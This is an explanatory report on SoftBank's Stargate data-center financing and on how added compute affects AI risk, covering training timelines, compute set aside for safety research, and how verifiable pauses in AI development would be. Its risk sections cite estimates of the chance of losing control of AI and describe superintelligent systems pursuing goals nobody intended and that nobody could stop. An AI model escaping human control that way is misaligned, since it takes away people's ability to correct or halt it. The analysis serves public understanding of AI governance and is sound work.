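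The largest item was the $3.7 billion charge on power equipment. Silver Bands 7 had rushed to reserve turbines and other machines, which can take years to arrive, and then changed its plans. It gave up $2.85 billion in deposits that suppliers would not refund, or 30% of what it had paid them, and changing and settling the contracts cost another $880 million. In return, it can receive discounts of up to $2.1 billion over ten years if it buys more equipment and meets certain conditions. SoftBank has not counted the discounts as an asset because the amount is uncertain.

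SoftBank's financing costs also rose, to about ¥462 billion for the quarter, 2.6 times the ¥175 billion of a year earlier. Part of the increase was a one-time charge for repaying the bridge loan early, so costs may be lower in the next quarter, but SoftBank will keep paying interest on the loans and bonds that replaced it.

Goto explained that SoftBank had hurried to secure scarce equipment and then had to reassess whether it had bought the right things. 서 (2026), in the Korean newspaper report *'닥공 경영' 손정의, AI 베팅 액셀만 밟다 5조 손실*, gives more detail. SoftBank had reserved more than 13 GW of generating equipment, including some for projects it had not yet started, according to the Financial Times. The losses came mainly from small gas turbines, which made up many of the machines and which suppliers can deliver sooner than large ones. Data center operators increasingly wanted to run on their own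 power all the time, not only in emergencies, and large turbines use less fuel for that.

SoftBank denied that the charge reflected weak demand for AI. It said that demand was above its expectations, that better equipment had become available, and that the gains from switching would considerably exceed the cost. It also said that the Ohio project was on schedule and that the charge was unrelated to that campus. The latter claim is plausible, since 13 GW is more than the campus could use, but Silver Bands 7 was buying for Ohio as well as for other sites. The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank had reserved far more turbines than it could possibly use. Both accounts could be right, since a company can order too much equipment in a growing market if it orders before it knows what its buildings need.

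Four days before the results, Musk claimed on X that SoftBank had defaulted on its turbine orders. Goto called this completely untrue, and the figures support him. SoftBank paid to change its contracts, and a supplier would be unlikely to offer ten years of discounts to a customer that had failed to pay.

### Whether the assets are enough

SoftBank responds to worries about its debt by saying that its assets are worth several times what it owes. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Even after the November loss, its net asset value was ¥59.8 trillion at the end of September, about 50% more than in March. SoftBank also expects OpenAI's next valuation to be higher, which would lower its loan-to-value ratio even if it repaid no debt.

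At the end of September, SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion, having paid $54.6 billion for them. The $45 billion gain is unrealized and based on prices from funding rounds in which SoftBank was itself a major buyer, including the $122 billion round, where it supplied nearly a quarter of the money. Other investors paid the same price, so SoftBank did not set the valuation alone, but nobody knows what the shares would sell for if SoftBank had to sell many of them.

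Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (August 2026) described SoftBank's ability to keep funding its ambitions as a key test for the wider AI investment boom. Analysts at the bank Macquarie wrote in November that SoftBank's holdings across software, chips and data centers had made it more sensitive to falls in AI shares, though they still considered its balance sheet resilient over the long term. The sensitivity matters more here because Arm's share price, OpenAI's valuation and OpenAI's ability to pay rent all depend on AI spending. A downturn would probably reduce both SoftBank's income and its collateral at a time when lenders would be asking for more.

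In August, when LTV was 13%, Goto called it "a very safe level or even too safe" and suggested that SoftBank might need to invest more, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026). By November, SoftBank's shares had fallen by more than half since June, and he said that this was not the time to invest aggressively. But SoftBank already has a lot to pay for. It has bought the data center investor DigitalBridge for $3.1 billion, agreed to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.4 billion and announced plans for a 5 GW data center in France, while SB Energy will be building in Ohio until 2032.

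## What more computing power means for AI risk

AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so whoever pays for data centers has some influence over how fast AI improves. Researchers disagree about whether more computing power makes a catastrophe more likely. Most of their work concerns AI data centers in general, so applying it to Stargate requires some inference.

### From compute to capability

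A company can use extra compute to improve its AI by training a larger model on more data or running more experiments to find better training methods. It can also run more copies of a finished model or let each copy reason for longer. Copies that are good at programming can help with the experiments.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from more than 30 countries, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. It cites OpenAI's $500 billion plan as one of the investments that could sustain this growth. It projects that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, so a campus the size of Pike County's could host one. More training compute has so far improved performance by fairly predictable amounts, but this may not continue. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as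 much as expected, which suggests that the gains don't always justify the cost.

If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.2 times in six months. A funding problem that delayed every new data center by six months would therefore make the largest training run on any given date about 45% as large as it would otherwise have been. This holds only if data center capacity is the bottleneck and the company would have used the extra capacity for training rather than for serving users.

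A run 2.2 times smaller would not leave a company six months behind, because training methods improve too. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year. Compute and methods together then grow 15-fold a year, and at that rate it takes about three and a half months to make up a factor of 2.2. (The real setback could be longer, since finding better methods also takes compute.)

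A more detailed model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a similar answer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) covers one company's progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a six-month delay in compute slows progress as much as halving the compute for research. Gan calculates that halving it adds 4.1 months.

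### Less time for safety work

If more compute brings powerful AI sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it. Gan's model gives an idea of how much that time could matter. It uses a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the 18 months at full speed carry a 75% chance of losing control of AI. It also assumes that a year of safety research at the normal level reduces all later danger by nearly two thirds, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By a rough calculation with Gan's equations, a six-month delay in compute would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 66%. These inputs are guesses, so the result only illustrates the argument.

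The best reply is that American data centers protect a lead over China, which gives the United States room to be careful. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and would soon have little left to learn. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research would need only 4.4 months.

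In the model, slowing down alone can also backfire. If only the leader puts a monthly ceiling on risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. But the follower keeps racing and catches up when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous, so the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. This is a good argument for having a lead, but a lead improves safety only if the leader eventually uses some of it to slow down. A company that builds faster and then uses its whole lead to train faster doesn't get that benefit.

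Some people also argue that steady building avoids a sudden jump in AI progress later. If companies stop training while factories keep making chips, the chips pile up, and progress could be very fast once training resumes. This is a serious objection to pausing training while construction continues, but a weak reason to build Stargate faster, because a delay in making and installing chips leaves few of them idle.

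### Whether large campuses are easier to control

A government that wanted to limit AI development could easily locate the campus in Pike County, Ohio. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, and the Ohio campus should be a thousand times that size. An operator can also cut power to a whole campus from one point, and the US government reportedly controls the electricity at this campus.

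A data center that does only AI work is also easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could compare its power use with what the operator has declared, which would be harder if the building also housed other power-hungry computing.

Stargate's large campuses are easier to find than small sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and they expect small hidden sites to matter more as dangerous capabilities need less compute. Putting chips in Ohio makes them easier to track only if they would otherwise have gone somewhere harder to find. OpenAI's main alternative was to rent from cloud companies, which also run very large sites.

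However, existing computing capacity may make restraint harder to agree on and verify. *Agreements Have a Clock* works through this argument for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development, each fearing that the other will secretly resume.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A cheater who is caught in time is back in the race and gets 1.0, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring. Under Gan's assumption about monitoring costs, that pays for inspections that would catch a cheater once every 18 months on average. Inspections at that rate take 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of catching a cheater. The agreement can therefore last only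 while a cheater would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater who starts later can move faster. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
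| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement fails after 18.9 months if compute doubles every six months, and after 10.9 if it doubles every three. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but neither country would join if monitoring costs twice as much. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although with Gan's own numbers the leader would restart and still finish first. The direction of the result is more believable than the dates, because the time to respond shrinks in nearly every version Gan tries.

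In Gan's main example, the follower's chips set the limit, whereas Stargate would add to the leader's chips. That addition matters if China also fears American cheating. When Gan assumes that the leader's growing compute shortens China's time to respond and that a 12-month lead would be decisive, the agreement lasts only 12.4 months.

The problem comes from compute growing during the pause, so a pause that also stopped new construction would largely avoid it. Inspectors could very easily verify a halt at a site like SoftBank's campus in Pike County, Ohio, but the pause may come too late to stop construction there. SoftBank plans to finish the campus in 2032, and the AI Futures Project's proposal has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040.

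### Debt, leases and the pressure to deploy

OpenAI has agreed to rent the Ohio campus for 20 years, and SoftBank and its lenders are relying on that rent. If OpenAI held back a model that seemed unsafe, it would lose revenue but still owe the rent. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes the general problem, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and investors then expect returns that may not arrive on time. By then, early choices may be hard to reverse. Herrera's framework is presented without data, so it shows how the pressure could arise but not how strong it is.

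SoftBank's shares plunged on 14 September 2026 after leading AI developers said that development should slow down, according to Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026). Other technology shares also fell. SoftBank's executives presumably noticed the drop, which suggests that investors expect a slowdown to cost the company money, though one day of trading is weak evidence.

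A shortage of money can also slow AI development. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If AI companies don't earn enough, they may cut investment sharply, which would end the fivefold annual growth. Lenders held Stargate back when they refused to finance OpenAI's own sites. But lenders have most of their power before a deal is signed. Once a company has committed to 20 years of rent, its need for money gives it a reason to use the building as fully as it can.

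Even then, a lease creates pressure to earn revenue, not specifically to build more dangerous models. OpenAI could pay its rent by serving existing models to more customers, but only if customers wanted that much capacity and the buildings suited the work. Anthropic warned in a 2026 securities filing, which Gan cites, that it could end up with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

### Compute for safety research

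More compute could make AI safer if companies used enough of it for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes a company that initially uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. A regulator can move compute to safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received, or about two months' worth.

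The best approach in the model is to move compute from customers to safety research and use more of it early, because safety knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a milder starting assumption. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

The best source of safety compute depends on what happens to the research chips once the company has built its most advanced AI. If they can all go to customers, slowing research makes customers wait longer for a large improvement in service, so taking safety compute from customers' current share does less harm. If customers would end up with less than about 63.5% of the compute, slowing research harms them less, and some of the safety compute should come from research too.

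These gains come from dividing compute differently, because Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute a company gives it. In that case, a company that doubled its data centers and kept the same shares would develop capabilities faster but learn no more about safety each month. Even doubling the safety share, from 5% to 10%, speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. This suggests that a bigger Stargate will not make AI safer by default, though the assumption may be too pessimistic, since some safety experiments need large models and a lot of compute.

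OpenAI promised in 2023 that, over four years, it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling superintelligence. The promise did not cover capacity obtained later, including all of Stargate. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. SoftBank has no obvious say in how much compute goes to safety at the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will install its own chips and presumably decide how to use them.

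### Son's views and the calls to slow down

SoftBank openly says that it wants to bring about artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* (July 2026), Clavel told investors that SoftBank aims to be "the world's leading ASI platform provider" and said of the ASI future, "we are building it."

Son is just as confident. He told shareholders in June that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI". He didn't rule out a crash, but compared AI to electronics and cars, which crashed in 1929 and then grew for decades (Tangermann, 2026, *Softbank CEO Who's Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI*).

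Son sounded more worried in Kyoto on 4 October. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, reports him saying that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control it. In a longer Chinese account, *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*, 卜 reports that Son considered powerful AI models a much greater threat than conflict between people. In the same speech, Son repeated his forecast that AI and robots will produce at least 20% of the world's economic output by 2040.

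Son's phrase "in the wrong hands" suggests that he was mainly worried about misuse. Many AI safety researchers also fear that a superintelligent system, even in the right hands, could pursue goals its developers never intended and that nobody could stop it. Son does not seem to have concluded that AI should slow down. Nine days later, nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarized an interview in which he argued for speeding AI up and trusting technology and ethical guidance to solve the problems. The summary is brief and secondhand, but it is consistent with SoftBank's investments.

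In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to Axios (*AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

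Altman gave his support a few weeks after OpenAI leased the Ohio campus. The two decisions can be consistent, because a company can build data centers for its customers and still develop new models more slowly. The measures Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) apply to models, not data centers. They include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, companies would have 30% to 50% more of it by the end of that wait. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

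### How much SoftBank's money changed

SoftBank's data centers have not sped up AI development, because none of them is running yet. When the joint venture stalled, OpenAI signed deals with other suppliers, so its training runs were probably delayed much less than Stargate was.

SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI shares have probably had a larger effect, since OpenAI could spend that money with any supplier. The Ohio campus should cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, chips included. At that price, SoftBank's $64.6 billion would pay for about 1.3 GW, slightly more than the original Abilene campus. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI has other expenses and rents much of its compute. Without SoftBank, other investors might also have provided some of the money, since they supplied about three quarters of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round.

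SoftBank could make more of a difference from 2028, when the first part of the Ohio campus is due to open. But Anthropic, Microsoft and Google were reportedly interested in the same site. If one of them would have used it anyway, SoftBank has mainly affected which company gets the compute rather than the total amount.

How much SoftBank's investment adds to the world's computing power depends on what is scarce. Bengio and colleagues think that chips and electricity are unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030 if companies keep investing, but they are much less sure that companies will. If money is the limit, an investor as willing to borrow as SoftBank adds to the total, most of all when more cautious investors are pulling out.
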